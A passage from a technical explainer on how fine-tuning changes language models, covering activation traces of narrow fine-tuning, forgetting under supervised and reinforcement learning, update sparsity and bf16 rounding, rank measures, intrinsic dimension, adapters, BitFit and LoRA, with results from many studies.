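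In one case, fine-tuning a four-layer BERT to classify preposition functions lowered its accuracy on that task from 86.3% to 85.1%. The correlation between the arrangement of labels in the training examples and that in the test examples also fell, from 0.82 to 0.44, and the two arrangements came to differ more than they did in the model's other tasks. The model may have adjusted its vectors to the training examples in ways that didn't carry over to new ones. This explanation is a guess, because it was the only such case in the experiments with five models and five tasks.

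### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on a single narrow subject can also change a model's activations on unrelated text. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) examined 33 models that researchers had fine-tuned for experiments. Some had learned false facts from invented documents, such as that cakes should bake at 450°F. Others had been trained on risky financial advice or a word-guessing game, and one had acquired a preference for cats from training on number sequences.

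Minder and colleagues ran each fine-tuned model and its original on 10,000 ordinary web texts and subtracted the activations (the vectors in a middle layer) for the first five tokens:

δ_j = average over texts of (h_j^fine-tuned − h_j^original)

They interpreted these average differences in two ways. First, they inserted δ_j into the processing of a neutral prompt and recorded which tokens the model predicted. For the model trained on financial advice, these included "high" and investing words such as "stocks" and "options". Second, they steered the models by adding a multiple of δ_j to the activations during text generation. When steered this way and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the model with a preference for cats wrote about a "cozy cat coffee".

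An AI agent given this information identified the general subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models, using at most five test prompts of its own. An agent without the information identified it for 39%, using up to 50 prompts.

This can be consistent with Merchant and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning hardly affects text unlike the task's. A small shift in the same direction on every text is easy to see in an average over 10,000 texts, but it barely changes how similar the tokens are to each other, which is what Merchant and colleagues measured.

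Minder and colleagues think the traces are a form of overfitting. If every training document is about baking, a model can lower its loss by representing baking on every input. To test this, they replaced the component of the fine-tuned model's activations along δ_j with the original model's. This raised the loss on the fine-tuning data in all three models tested and lowered it on ordinary text in two of them, as one would expect if the constant shift was harmful there. In the third model, replacing other directions did about as much damage, so the result was unclear.

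Mixing unrelated text into the training data removed much of the trace. Even one unrelated document for every ten about the narrow subject reduced the trace considerably, though some models then learned the false facts less well. Broad chat training left little or no trace. Findings from narrowly fine-tuned models may therefore not apply to the assistants people use.

Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, separated such changes into individual directions. Their method builds on the crosscoder, which approximates both models' activations from one shared list of features, only a few of them active at a time:

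h^original ≈ W_original z,  h^fine-tuned ≈ W_fine-tuned z

The vector z contains the strengths of the features, and each feature has a direction in each model. An ordinary crosscoder tends to miss the effects of narrow fine-tuning. It has few active features to spend, and common features that both models share reduce its error more than small, rare changes do. Kassem and colleagues reserved most of the list for features that may differ between the models, and added a loss for failing to reproduce the difference in activations with those features alone:

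L_Δ = ‖(h^fine-tuned − h^original) − (W_fine-tuned − W_original) z_Δ‖²

Here z_Δ is z with the shared features set to zero. They also included texts written by each of the two models, where the effects of fine-tuning are easier to see.

The method found features linked to the fine-tuned behaviour in all 10 models tested, compared with 6 for the best earlier crosscoder. No feature stood out when two identical models were compared, so the added loss doesn't seem to create false differences. The method doesn't use an agent to question the model, yet its results were comparable to those of Minder and colleagues' method on most kinds of fine-tuning. They were weaker on the model fine-tuned to like cats.

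Steering with these features also worked in the original models. One of them correctly rejected the claim that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, but accepted it when Kassem and colleagues added the baking feature. The original model can't have learned this invented claim, so its response shows that its later layers can use the feature, not that it already held the belief.

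### When fine-tuning distorts good features

Fine-tuning can improve a model's accuracy on its task while making it worse at handling new kinds of input. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compared full fine-tuning with training only the output layer on ten image-classification datasets. Full fine-tuning was on average 2 percentage points more accurate on test images similar to the training images. It was 7 points less accurate on images that differed from them, such as sketches instead of photographs.

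They traced this to the head's random starting weights. A simple example with one feature shows how the damage happens. Suppose a model predicts

ŷ = v(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂)

where v is the head and b₁ and b₂ are pretrained. The right answer is always x₁ + x₂, and pretraining has already found the perfect feature, b₁ = b₂ = 1. All the model needs is v = 1, but v starts at 0. In the training data, x₂ happens to be 0 in every example.

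With full fine-tuning, v and b₁ both grow until their product is 1. If gradient descent takes very small steps on the squared error, they end at v ≈ 0.79 and b₁ ≈ 1.27. The training examples never involve x₂, so b₂ gets no gradient and stays at 1. The model fits its training data perfectly, but for a new input with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1 it predicts 0.79 instead of 1. This error occurs because the head adapted to the feature as it changed for familiar inputs, but the feature didn't change for unfamiliar ones.

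Training the head first avoids this. With b₁ and b₂ frozen, v rises to 1 and the error falls to zero, so b₁ doesn't change when it is later unfrozen. On the real datasets some error remains, but it is smaller, so the features change less. There, training the head first and then the whole network was 1 point better than ordinary full fine-tuning on familiar images and 10 points better on unfamiliar ones.

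Kumar and colleagues proved their results for a two-layer linear network and ran their experiments on images, so the size of the effect may differ for language. But GPT and BERT also start fine-tuning with a random head on top of pretrained layers. ULMFiT trained the last layer before unfreezing the others, which may have helped for the same reason.

### More pretraining can make fine-tuning harder

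Longer pretraining usually gives a better model, but it can give a worse one after fine-tuning. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) compared two pretraining checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with a billion parameters. After instruction tuning, the checkpoint pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did over 2% worse on several standard benchmarks than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion.

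Springer and colleagues think this happens because the weights become more sensitive to any change as pretraining continues. When they added random noise of a fixed size to the weights of models at different stages of pretraining, the models that had trained for longer lost more of their ability to predict text. Fine-tuning also changes the weights, though not randomly. At first, extra pretraining improves the model by more than it increases the damage from fine-tuning, but past some point the damage grows faster than the improvement.

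That point depends on how far fine-tuning moves the weights. A lower learning rate does less damage, but the model may not learn the task as well. The 2.3 trillion tokens found for OLMo-1B is therefore not a general limit, and many later models were trained on far more. Still, the result means that a developer can't choose the best starting point for fine-tuning by pretraining loss alone, as the weight decay experiments also showed.

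### Forgetting under supervised and reinforcement learning

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared SFT, which trains a model on outputs from elsewhere, with RL, which reinforces the model's own outputs. The tasks were mathematics, science questions, tool use and robot control. When both methods reached similar performance on the new task, RL had preserved more of the model's earlier abilities.

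They explain this by how far each method moves the model's output probabilities on the new task. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in style A with probability 0.3, correctly in style B with probability 0.1, and wrongly with probability 0.6. Many new distributions would be fully correct. An idealized form of RL, which samples answers and reinforces the correct ones equally, keeps the two styles in proportion and ends at 0.75 for A and 0.25 for B. If all the examples for SFT are in style B, SFT moves the probability of B to 1. The Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new distribution from the original is

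- for RL: 0.75 log(0.75/0.3) + 0.25 log(0.25/0.1) = 0.92
- for SFT: log(1/0.1) = 2.30

In this case, RL reaches the fully correct distribution closest to the original. The distribution SFT reaches depends on its training examples and can be much further away.

Shenfeld and colleagues found that this divergence, measured on the new task, predicted how much a model forgot, regardless of the training method. They tested this explanation in a small experiment with handwritten digits, where several labels counted as correct for each image. When they chose SFT labels that minimized the divergence, SFT caused even less forgetting than RL. This suggests that RL reduces forgetting only by keeping the model close to the original. In a comparison of training methods, those that trained on the model's own outputs caused less forgetting, whether or not they also used its wrong answers.

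SFT could therefore preserve more of the model's performance on old tasks if its examples resembled what the model might have written anyway. The advantage of RL should shrink when the original model almost never produces a correct answer, because then any method has to change its outputs a lot. Shenfeld and colleagues leave open how changing the model's outputs on a new task damages its performance on old ones.

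## Does full fine-tuning change every parameter?

Full fine-tuning allows every parameter to change. Depending on what they measured, researchers have reported that it changes a small fraction of the weights, nearly all of them, or hardly anything. Much of the disagreement disappears if one separates four quantities:

- how many parameters training may change, which is all of them here (LoRA and similar methods allow far fewer)
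- how many stored values differ afterwards (the share that stay the same is the update sparsity)
- how large the change is, usually given as the length of the update ΔW divided by the length of the original weights, where length means the square root of the sum of squares
- how many independent directions the update uses, which is its rank

The number of entries an update changes does not determine its rank. Adding 0.001 to the diagonal of a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix changes only 1,000 of its million entries, so the update sparsity is 99.9%, yet the update has rank 1,000, the highest possible. Adding 0.001 to every entry instead gives an update of rank 1, with a Frobenius norm about 32 times as large.

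### Unchanged weights after reinforcement learning

In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared public models before and after a stage of training and counted the weights that stayed the same to within 10⁻⁵. Some of the models had been trained by RL with algorithms such as GRPO, which samples several answers to a question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Others had been trained on preferences, for example with DPO (direct preference optimization), which takes pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other.

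In the main comparison of ten models, 68.5% to 96.0% of the weights were unchanged after RL or preference training, compared with only 6% to 15% after SFT. Long training didn't remove the effect: 86.0% of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's weights were unchanged after more than 8,000 steps of RL. In another preference-trained model, reported in the appendix, only 53% were unchanged.

The changed weights were scattered across the network. Nearly every matrix had a similar share of changed weights, except in layer normalisation, where almost nothing changed. In the four models with reported ranks, the average rank of the updates was 99.2% to 99.8% of the maximum.

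Mukherjee and colleagues then retrained two models from the same starting point, updating only the weights that had changed the first time. Each came out nearly the same as the fully fine-tuned model, with 94.0% of weights matching for DPO and 90.5% for an RL method called PRIME. Average test scores were slightly higher than with full fine-tuning, at 41.9 against 40.3 for DPO and 72.2 against 69.8 for PRIME. All of the weights matched at a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, but that is a lenient test because, at the learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, a weight would need around 200 steps in the same direction to move that far.

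They attributed the sparsity mainly to training on text close to what the model would write itself. SFT on a model's own correct answers left 91.2% and 69.4% of the weights unchanged in two cases, while DPO on unfamiliar answers left only about 7% unchanged. Removing the penalty that keeps an RL model's outputs close to the original's made almost no difference (68.8% against 69.8%). This explanation resembles the one in *RL's Razor* for why RL causes less forgetting. But several of these models came from different groups, so their learning rates may have differed as well as their data.

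### How rounding hides small steps

The number format is a simpler explanation. Developers usually store and run language models in bf16, which keeps only 8 significant bits of each number, so the gap between neighbouring values grows with the size of the number. Near 0.02, the gap is about 0.00012, and a weight has to move by about half of that before it rounds to the next value.

RL typically uses a learning rate of around 3 × 10⁻⁶. The usual optimizer, Adam, divides each gradient by a running estimate of its typical size, so every weight moves by roughly the learning rate at each step, whether its gradient is large or small. This gives the number of steps that a weight needs to reach its next bf16 value:

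| Size of the weight | Gap between bf16 values | Steps needed, all in one direction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.000004 | 1 |
| 0.002 | 0.000015 | 3 |
| 0.02 | 0.00012 | about 20 |
| 0.2 | 0.00098 | about 160 |

Whether steps too small to change a bf16 weight individually have any effect depends on how the training program stores the weights. In standard mixed-precision training, the program keeps a master copy in fp32, a 32-bit format with 24 significant bits, and rounds it to bf16 each time it runs the model. Small steps add up in the master copy, and after about 20 of them the bf16 value near 0.02 changes. If the program keeps only bf16 weights, rounding erases each step, and the weight stays the same however long training lasts.

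Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, measured gradients and weight changes in five models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, each trained with GRPO for 400 steps. About 99% of the gradients at each step were non-zero, but about 99% of the bf16 values stayed the same from one step to the next, and more than 98% did even in the steps with the most changes. Training therefore produces updates for nearly all the weights, but most are too small to change the bf16 value. Mukherjee and colleagues had instead supposed that training ignores the unchanged weights when they described most weights in their PRIME run as never updated.

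Rounding may also help explain why SFT looks so different. Miahi and Belilovsky found that their RL runs became unstable at learning rates above about 5 × 10⁻⁶, and SFT usually uses higher rates. The best evidence that the learning rate matters comes from *What a Weight Update Buys*, in which Shiromani (2026) trained Qwen2.5-0.5B with both SFT and DPO at the same three rates. When the weights were kept only in bf16, 99% of them never changed at a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, 90 to 91% at 5 × 10⁻⁶, and 36 to 46% at 5 × 10⁻⁵. Neither method trained on the model's own outputs, so sparse updates don't require such data.

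The data may still have an effect, because steps accumulate only if they keep pointing in the same direction, and text the model already predicts well might give gradients that mostly cancel out. But when Miahi and Belilovsky trained on answers from versions of the model up to 31 steps old, the sparsity of single steps stayed above 98.5%, so the answers' age had little effect on sparsity at a fixed learning rate.

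### What counts as a change

The fixed tolerance of 10⁻⁵ also affects the count. For weights smaller than about 0.002, neighbouring bf16 values are less than 10⁻⁵ apart, so a weight can move to a different stored value and still count as unchanged. Mukherjee and colleagues report in their appendix that lowering the tolerance to 10⁻⁸ reduces the sparsity of the model with 96.0% sparsity to 71.8%, and reduces the sparsity of a model trained with PPO, another RL algorithm, from 80.8% to 52.5%. It makes almost no difference for one of the GRPO models.

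Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, instead counted a weight as unchanged only if its bf16 value was exactly the same. By this measure, RL left 36% to 92% of weights unchanged, and SFT left 0.6% to 18.8%. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sparsity Curse*, measured two of the same RL models with the 10⁻⁵ tolerance and found 77% and 70% of weights unchanged, compared with 54% and 46% under the exact comparison. They also found that one mathematics model kept 60% of its weights after SFT, which usually changes nearly all of them.

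*What Broke & Why* (2026) uses a coarser threshold, counting a weight as changed only if it moved by more than 1% of the standard deviation of the weights in its matrix. By that standard, 200 steps of RL with full fine-tuning changed none of the weights in a 14-billion-parameter model, so a sparsity figure means little unless its threshold is also given.

### Do the pretrained weights determine where changes appear?

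Zhu and colleagues accept that bf16 makes updates look sparser than they are, but they don't think rounding is the underlying cause. They argue that training programs keep an fp32 copy of the weights, so small updates could add up in any of them. If the same weights remain unchanged throughout training, something must be directing the larger changes to other weights.

They propose that three things happen in turn. RL moves the model's output probabilities only slightly at each step, which keeps the weight updates small. The structure of the pretrained weights then directs these updates away from each matrix's principal directions, the few along which it has the strongest effect. Finally, rounding hides the remaining changes where they are small.

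One study found that separate RL runs change many of the same weights. It compared five models trained from the same starting point on different data and with different algorithms. In one layer, about 58% of the weights changed by either of two runs were changed by both, compared with about 43% expected by chance. The runs also changed small weights more often than chance would predict, and principal weights (those largest in a low-rank approximation of the weight matrix) less often.

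To test for a causal role, they rotated some of the attention matrices in Qwen3-4B-Base without changing the model's outputs, then ran RL again. The overlap with the original run fell to chance in the rotated layers but stayed high in the other layers.

This shows that the pretrained weights affect where changes appear, but it doesn't distinguish the two explanations. Rotating a matrix mixes its entries, so different entries become small, and small weights are the ones that can change visibly in bf16. Rounding alone would therefore be expected to cause the same loss of overlap.

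The fp32 copy doesn't guarantee that every weight will change, because steps don't all point the same way. If their directions were random, the distance a weight travels would grow with the square root of the number of steps. A weight near 0.02 would then need about 400 steps to change instead of 20, and one near 0.2 would need about 27,000. Large weights could therefore stay unchanged through most RL runs even if nothing directed the updates away from them.

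Zhu and colleagues also found that RL rotated the principal directions of the weights much less than SFT did. But their bound on this rotation is proportional to the size of the update, and RL updates are smaller. A better test of their theory would compare RL and SFT updates of equal size, made in fp32.

RL runs can change the same weights in different ways. Wu and colleagues found that the updates of two such runs were almost perpendicular in nearly every layer. As a result, merging RL models by averaging or adding their updates worked badly, though the same methods improved SFT models.

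### What changes in fp32

Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SparseRL-Sync*, compared the same RL updates in several number formats. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model with 30 billion parameters, using GRPO, and counted how many weights changed at each step:

| Format | Weights changed per step |
|---|---|
| fp32 (master copy) | 99.46% |
| fp16 (11 significant bits) | 2.43% |
| bf16 (8 significant bits) | 0.61% |
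| fp8 | 0.07% |

Four other RL methods gave nearly the same fp32 and bf16 figures, so the sparsity appears when the program rounds the weights. According to Zhu and colleagues, *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld et al.) found the same for complete runs, in which training in fp32 removed most of the sparsity but did not improve the model's performance on its task.

*Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (Altaf, 2026) made the comparison for SFT and ordinary language-model training, using Qwen2.5-0.5B and SmolLM2-360M. In the first runs, which kept the weights in bf16, 77% to 98% of the weights never changed. Altaf discarded those runs and repeated the training with fp32 weights, after which at most one weight in about 100,000 was unchanged.

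Rounding only at the end of training can be enough to make an update look sparse. Shiromani repeated the published DPO stage of OLMo 2 1B with an fp32 master copy. Converting the two resulting models to bf16 left 47.8% and 47.9% of their weights identical to the starting point. In the published model, the figure is 47.9%. (Altaf gives 39% for the same model, without counting the token vectors.)

The sparsity is still real for the model that people run. That model computes with the bf16 values, so a change that doesn't alter a bf16 value has no effect on its next output. Large RL systems often train on one group of machines and generate answers on another, so they have to send the new weights across after each update. Miahi and Belilovsky sent only the bf16 values that had changed. For a 7-billion-parameter model, this reduced the transfer from 14 gigabytes to about 140 megabytes, and the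 receiving machines ended up with exactly the same weights.

Shenfeld and colleagues found that the shift in a model's output probabilities predicted forgetting more consistently than the size or sparsity of its weight changes did. This makes it seem unlikely that RL preserves a model's earlier abilities because it changes fewer weights, an explanation Mukherjee and colleagues had suggested.

### How large is the change?

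Full fine-tuning changes almost every weight, but usually only slightly. The size of the change differs by a factor of hundreds between stages of training. In OLMo 2 1B, Altaf found that SFT changed the attention and feed-forward matrices by 9.8% of their size, while the DPO and RL stages that followed each changed them by less than half a percent. In seven pairs of models, the update from an ordinary base model to its instruction-tuned version was between 1% and 13%. Some specialist models for mathematics and programming, which had far more additional training, had updates about as large as the weights themselves.

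*Sparse but Critical* (2026) compares RL and SFT applied separately to the same starting model, using one model with 7 billion parameters and one with 32 billion. RL changed the weights much less than SFT in both. The small updates in later stages are therefore probably not due only to SFT having already made most of the necessary changes.

A small update can have a large effect. Shiromani measured this with a quantity called leverage:

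ρ = (change in output probabilities from the real update) / (change from a random update of the same size)

Both changes are Kullback–Leibler divergences in the limit of very small updates. A leverage of 1 means that the update affects the outputs no more than random noise would. For Olmo 3 7B and OLMo 2 1B, the results included:

| Stage | Size of the update | Leverage |
|---|---|---|
| Late stretches of pretraining (Olmo 3) | 37–38% | 0.8–0.95 |
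| SFT (Olmo 3) | 15–16% | 5.4–5.7 |
| RL directly from the base model (Olmo 3) | 0.06–0.15% | 388–1,508 |
| DPO (OLMo 2) | 0.09% | 1,452 |
| RL after DPO (OLMo 2) | 0.05% | 563 |

The divergence grows with the square of the update's size, so at a leverage of 400, random noise would have to be about 20 times as large as the update to change the outputs as much. In pretraining, the noise of individual steps also accumulates and makes up most of the distance the weights travel over long stretches, so the pretraining figures don't mean that the model learned nothing in hundreds of thousands of steps.

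The table also exaggerates the difference between the methods themselves, because larger updates tend to have less leverage. In controlled runs with Qwen2.5-0.5B, SFT and DPO both had less leverage the further they moved the weights. When both had moved the weights by about 0.1%, DPO had only two to four times the leverage of SFT. Details of the training recipe had a comparable effect on leverage. With the same starting model, the published DPO recipe for OLMo 2 had about five to six times the leverage of a plain DPO recipe, mostly because of its loss function and larger batches.

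Altaf tested whether a change of ordinary size is harmless when its direction is random. The model was Qwen3-0.6B, which comes in a base version and an instruction-tuned version. Altaf measured the size of the real update in each matrix and added random numbers of the same total size to the base model:

| Model | GSM8K accuracy | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 59.5% | 18.1 |
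| Base + random update | 4–5% | 33.1 |
| Base + real update (the instruction-tuned model) | 64.5% | 50.1 |

The random update destroyed nearly all of the model's ability to solve arithmetic problems. Adding a random update of this size to the instruction-tuned model did almost as much damage, reducing accuracy from 64.5% to 11.9%. The test covers only one small model and one task, but it shows that the size of a weight change doesn't indicate how much of its ability the model will keep. The real update left the model with higher perplexity on Wikipedia text than the random one did, yet it improved the model's arithmetic.

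### How many directions does an update use?

Any weight update can be written as a sum of simple pieces:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece of the update responds to one direction v in the input and adds something along one direction u to the output, with a strength given by the singular value σ. The rank counts the pieces with non-zero strength, but for real updates it is nearly always the maximum, as it is for random noise. Researchers therefore use graded measures of rank, which differ in how much weight they give to weak directions.

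The table gives five of them. The third column applies each to a small matrix whose four singular values are 10, 1, 1 and 1. The remaining columns give Altaf's averages for Qwen2.5-0.5B, as percentages of the maximum rank. The update comes from SFT on 10,000 instructions, and the noise is the difference between two random initialisations of the model. Here p is each direction's share of the energy, σ²/Σσ², and q is σ/Σσ.

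| Measure | Definition | Example | SFT update | Pretrained weights | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold count | directions with σ at least 1% of the largest | 4 | 97.3% | 97.6% | 99.6% |
| Effective rank | exp(−Σ q log q) | 2.2 | 81.6% | 84.6% | 92.8% |
| 90% energy rank | fewest directions with 90% of the energy | 1 | 54.1% | 59.0% | 71.6% |
| Participation ratio | 1/Σp² | 1.1 | 38.1% | 53.7% | 75.4% |
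| Stable rank | 1/p for the strongest direction | 1.0 | 9.7% | 17.8% | 43.6% |

The update has a few strong directions and a long tail of weak ones, so it looks almost like noise by the threshold count but is 4.5 times more concentrated than noise by stable rank. The strongest direction holds 4.2% of the energy, compared with 0.6% in noise, and the tail holds most of the rest. Altaf at first concluded from the 97% figure that fine-tuning updates were diffuse, but changed that view after comparing each measure with its value for noise.

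The same pattern held for 13 pairs of published models with up to 8 billion parameters. Their threshold counts were 91% to 99%, and their stable ranks were 1.6 to 27 times lower than those of noise.

Rounding is again a problem for the smallest updates because it adds a little noise to every matrix, and that noise spreads across nearly all directions. In the OLMo 2 DPO and RL updates, only 13% and 3% of the directions, respectively, were stronger than anything rounding could have produced. This casts doubt on Mukherjee and colleagues' finding that updates are nearly full rank. They also used models stored in bf16 and don't state how strong a direction had to be to count, so many of the directions they counted may have come from rounding.

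Training produces updates more concentrated than noise even when the data is scrambled, so concentration doesn't make an update special, either. Altaf gave Qwen2.5-0.5B the same amount of training on instructions, Wikipedia articles and Python code, and the stable ranks were 9.7%, 9.3% and 9.4%. Wikipedia text with its words in random order gave the most concentrated update, at 4.2%, which Altaf couldn't explain. Preference training gave 5.3% with real labels and 5.5% with half of the preferences swapped, which left no overall preference to learn.

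The SFT version of OLMo 2 1B was trained from a checkpoint late in pretraining, not from the main published base model. Its weights have a cosine similarity of 0.995 with that checkpoint and 0.00 with the published base model, so the SFT and published base models are unrelated. Yet the difference between them has a stable rank of 7.7%, close to the 8.0% of the real SFT update, so the rank alone would not reveal that someone had used the wrong base model.

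### A dispute over effective rank

In *Timber*, Taiqiang Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), a different group from that of *Sparsity Curse*, compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama and Qwen models. According to Altaf, they measured the effective rank of the full weight matrices, rather than the rank of the update, and found that it was about 85% of the maximum both before and after tuning. They took this as support for the idea that post-training changes a model only superficially, mainly affecting its style of answering.

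When Altaf reproduced the measurement in Qwen3-0.6B, post-training changed the effective rank of the weights by only 0.13%, and the random update that ruined the model's arithmetic changed it by only about 0.5%. Adding ΔW can't change any singular value of W by more than the largest singular value of ΔW, so a small update leaves the large singular values of W nearly unchanged. Effective rank therefore stays nearly constant whether the update improves the model or damages it, and can't be used to determine whether post-training is shallow or deep.

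*Timber* also proposes a way to improve instruction-tuned models. The method keeps the strongest directions of the update, up to its effective rank, and shrinks the others to a fifth of their strength. Wu, Yang and colleagues reported that this raised the accuracy of Qwen3-0.6B on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, from 23.7% to 28.8%.

Effective rank is high for almost any update, so the cutoff removes very little. In Qwen3-0.6B, it keeps 83% of the directions and 98.9% of the energy. In Altaf's tests, the edit left GSM8K accuracy at 62.3% and changed GPQA-Diamond accuracy from 25.9% to 26.9%, well within the margin of error. Multiplying the whole update by about 0.75, with no cutoff, raised GSM8K accuracy to 65.8% but seems to have lowered GPQA-Diamond accuracy to 22.9%, so it isn't a general improvement.

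Altaf used different prompts from Wu, Yang and colleagues, capped answers at a shorter length, and didn't test the mode in which the model reasons at length before answering. Under these conditions, the results rule out a five-point gain from the edit on GPQA-Diamond, but not a gain of one to three points.

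## How few trained parameters are enough?

Full fine-tuning changes nearly every weight in a model, but a task may need far fewer trained parameters. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, estimated how many by restricting weight changes to randomly chosen directions.

### Random directions

Write all D pretrained parameters as one long vector θ₀. Instead of adjusting each of them, train a short vector z of d numbers and compute

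θ = θ₀ + Mz

M is a random D × d matrix that never changes, and z starts at zero, so training begins at the pretrained model. For example, a model might have three parameters, θ₀ = (0.5, −0.2, 0.1), a single trained number z, and M = (0.3, −0.8, 0.4). If training moves z to 0.1, the parameters become (0.53, −0.28, 0.14). Training z changes all three parameters, but only in the proportions set by M.

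Random directions can lead to a good setting of the parameters if there are many good settings. In three-dimensional space, for example, a random line through a point almost always meets a given plane, so if the good settings form a plane, one trained number is enough to reach one of them. If they form a line, it takes two trained numbers, because a random line through the point almost always misses a given line.

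Aghajanyan and colleagues looked for the smallest d at which a model reached 90% of the score it got from full fine-tuning, and called this the intrinsic dimension of the task for that model. A dense M with d = 1,000 would take up 1.42 terabytes for RoBERTa Large, so they used a structured random matrix that a program can apply without storing it. In the version that worked best, each layer also had a trained scale for its share of the change, which counts towards d. They reported these dimensions for MRPC, with 3,700 labelled pairs of sentences, and QQP, with 363,000 pairs of questions:

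| Model | Parameters | MRPC | QQP |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT Base | 110 million | 1,608 | 8,030 |
| BERT Large | 340 million | 1,037 | 1,200 |
| RoBERTa Base | 125 million | 896 | 896 |
| RoBERTa Large | 355 million | 207 | 774 |

For RoBERTa Large, 207 numbers were enough for MRPC, which is less than a kilobyte of data.

The larger model of each pair needed fewer trained parameters, and the same trend held on MRPC across more than a dozen models with different pretraining methods. Aghajanyan and colleagues also pretrained a RoBERTa Base from scratch and measured the intrinsic dimension of six tasks as pretraining progressed. It kept falling for every task, although pretraining never used the tasks' labels. Harder tasks had higher intrinsic dimensions throughout.

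The 90% threshold is lenient. If full fine-tuning gives 85% accuracy, the restricted model needs only 76.5%. On a yes-or-no task where guessing gives 50%, that is about three quarters of the improvement over guessing. On the other hand, well-chosen directions should reach the same accuracy with fewer trained parameters than random ones.

### Adapters and bias terms

Engineers had a practical reason to train fewer parameters, since nine fully fine-tuned tasks mean storing nine copies of the model. Houlsby, Giurgiu and colleagues (2019), in *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP*, froze BERT and inserted small trainable networks, called adapters, at two places in each layer:

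h ← h + W_up f(W_down h)

In an adapter, W_down shrinks the vector h to a few dozen or a few hundred numbers, f applies a nonlinear function, and W_up expands the result. Both matrices start near zero, so at first the adapter passes h through almost unchanged. With BERT Large, adapters scored 80.0 on GLUE and full fine-tuning scored 80.4, but adapters required training only 3.6% as many parameters per task. Fine-tuning only the top few layers did much worse on GLUE.

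When Raffel and colleagues applied ULMFiT's gradual unfreezing to T5, the model scored 82.5 on GLUE, compared with 83.3 when they trained every parameter from the start of fine-tuning.

Ben-Zaken, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2021), in *BitFit*, trained only a new output layer and BERT's existing bias terms, the constants added after multiplying by a weight matrix. The bias terms make up about 0.09% of BERT Base's parameters. This method averaged 82.4 on GLUE's validation data, against 82.3 for full fine-tuning. It did better on small datasets like RTE (72.3 against 70.5) and worse on large ones like QQP (84.0 against 87.1). On SQuAD, it also did better than full fine-tuning when both were trained on small portions of the data, and worse when the portions were larger.

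The choice of parameters mattered too. Training the same number of randomly selected parameters gave an average of 78.5. The biases added to the keys in attention didn't change at all, because adding a constant vector b to every key adds the same amount, q · b, to all of a query's scores, which leaves the softmax output unchanged.

### LoRA

Adapters slow a model down because each one is an extra step that must wait for the previous step to finish. With them, GPT-2 Medium took 21 to 30% longer to process a single short text. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) avoided the delay with an addition that can be merged into the existing weights after training.

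Full fine-tuning of an m × n matrix W₀ adds an update ΔW with mn free entries. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes W₀ and writes the update as the product of two thin matrices:

W = W₀ + (α/r) BA

B has m rows and r columns, A has r rows and n columns, and α is a fixed constant. The product BA is m × n, but its rank is at most r. Training adjusts r(m + n) numbers. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and r = 8, that is 8 × 8,192 = 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or about 0.4%. At r = 256, training adjusts 2.1 million numbers, or 12.5%.

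A starts with random values and B with zeros, so BA is zero and training begins at the pretrained model. They can't both start at zero. If G is the gradient of the loss with respect to W, then, leaving out the constant α/r, the gradients for the two matrices are

∂J/∂B = GAᵀ,  ∂J/∂A = BᵀG

If A and B both started at zero, neither would change during training. When only B starts at zero and A is random, the first step of plain gradient descent changes B to −ηGAᵀ, so the update BA becomes −ηGAᵀA. This is the full fine-tuning step restricted to r random input directions, much as in the intrinsic-dimension experiments. A also changes from the second step on, so LoRA can learn better directions.

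After training, a program can add BA to W₀ once and run the model at its usual speed, or keep the two separate and switch tasks by swapping small files. For GPT-3, Hu and colleagues reduced the file for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes, using r = 4 on only the query and value matrices. Training took 350 gigabytes of memory instead of 1.2 terabytes, mainly because the optimizer keeps running averages only for trained parameters.

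On GPT-3, LoRA matched or beat full fine-tuning on all three tasks tested. With 4.7 million trained parameters, compared with 175 billion for full fine-tuning, its accuracy was 73.4% at turning questions into database queries (full fine-tuning reached 73.8%) and 91.7% on MNLI (full fine-tuning reached 89.5%). Raising the rank r hardly helped, with accuracy on the database task going from 73.4% at r = 1 to 73.5% at r = 64. When Hu and colleagues compared the directions learned at r = 8 and r = 64, only the strongest overlapped much, and they suspected that the others were mostly noise. They didn't expect small ranks to work for every task, though. They thought retraining the whole model could certainly do better on a task in a language absent from pretraining.

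### Harder material

MNLI was an easy test for models of that size. Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, chose harder ones. They trained Llama 2 7B on programming and on mathematics, in each case both on up to 20 billion tokens of ordinary text and on a much smaller set of questions with answers. They tested programming with HumanEval, a set of 164 short problems, and mathematics with GSM8K. They tuned the learning rate separately for each method, and applied LoRA to all the matrices in a layer. The best scores were:

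| Training data | Test | LoRA, rank 256 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python code | HumanEval | 22.4% | 26.3% |
| Programming questions | HumanEval | 49.8% | 49.7% |
| Mathematical web pages | GSM8K | 20.3% | 29.3% |
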